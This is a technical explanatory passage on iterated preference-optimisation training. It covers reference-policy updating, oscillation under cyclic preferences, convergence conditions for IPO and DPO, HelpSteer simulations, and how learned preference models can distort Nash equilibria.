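Developers often train a policy, collect labels on its responses and train again. Chen and colleagues model this process with two settings. A share λ of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution. The reference policy is a blend in which α is the weight on the current policy, so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it in every round. With exact preference probabilities, each round of IPO gives

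π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w_t(y)/τ),

where w_t(y) is the average win rate of y against that round's mix of responses.

If this process converges, the final policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/(τ(1 − α))). Updating the reference therefore weakens the penalty from τ to τ(1 − α), even if none of the labelled responses come from the current policy. In the earlier example with two responses, an 80% preference and τ = 1, the policy produces the preferred response 57% of the time after one round of IPO and 95% of the time after repeated training with α = 0.9.

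With α = 1, nothing holds the policy near the original reference. Chen and colleagues prove that policies trained with either IPO or DPO then eventually always give the top response, if preferences satisfy a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. IPO's bounded target limits how much the policy changes in each round of training, but not the total change over many rounds.

Cyclic preferences can instead keep the policy from settling. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the original reference policy and the fixed distribution are both uniform. The uniform policy is a fixed point of IPO training, but a policy that starts near it moves away and oscillates if

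α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

For a 60% cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, this happens when τ is below 0.058. The threshold for DPO is 0.23, four times as high, because log-odds rise four times as fast as probabilities near an even split. With α = 0.9, the thresholds rise to 0.13 and, for DPO, 0.53. With α = 1, both methods are unstable for every τ.

When α = 0 and λ = 1, the fixed point is the regularised Nash equilibrium. Nash-MD converges to it at any τ because it takes small steps, but training IPO to completion in each round can overshoot it.

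Chen and colleagues also prove that IPO training converges from any starting policy if

α + λM/(2τ) < 1.

Here M measures the strength of the preferences as the largest factor by which the matrix of preference probabilities, with 1/2 subtracted from each entry, can lengthen a vector. For the 60% cycle with α = 0 and λ = 1, τ must exceed 0.087, which is not far above the point where oscillation begins. But M can grow with the number of responses. For 1,000 responses with unknown preferences, the guarantee would require τ to exceed about 250, which would leave the policy almost unchanged.

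To test these predictions, Chen and colleagues simulated training on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on five qualities. They took four responses per prompt, chose a quality at random for each pair and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. The preferences satisfied strong stochastic transitivity for 4,924 of the 7,497 prompts and contained majority cycles for 118. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or λ/τ produced more concentrated policies for the transitive prompts and stronger average oscillation for the cyclic ones.

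These simulations apply the update formula to four probabilities at a time, without training a language model. The random choice of qualities creates cycles, so the 118 cases don't show how often people's preferences are cyclic.

### Nash methods and learned preferences

Nash learning evaluates the policy's own responses instead of fitting the policy's log-ratios to a fixed set of pairs. In the one-parameter example, responses 1, 2 and 3 beat the uniform policy 50%, 70% and 30% of the time. With accurate preference probabilities, Nash learning starts by moving towards response 2, however often each pair was compared. Reinforcement learning on IPO's average win rates would do the same. IPO's reversal in that example comes from fitting the policy to unevenly sampled pairs, not from its objective.

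The equilibrium doesn't depend on μ when the preference probabilities are exact, but a preference model has to learn them from sampled pairs. In the cycle where 90% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, the equilibrium gives c two-thirds of the time. Suppose the developer collects no labels comparing a with c, and the model estimates that preference by multiplying the odds from the other two pairs, as Bradley–Terry would. It predicts that 93% prefer a to c, so the learned equilibrium always gives a, although 60% of people prefer c.

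A preference model that is accurate on every pair protects against this. If each predicted probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth, no policy can beat the learned equilibrium more than 55% of the time, ignoring the KL penalty. A small average error on the sampled pairs does not guarantee this, because the strongest opponent may use responses that are rare in those pairs.
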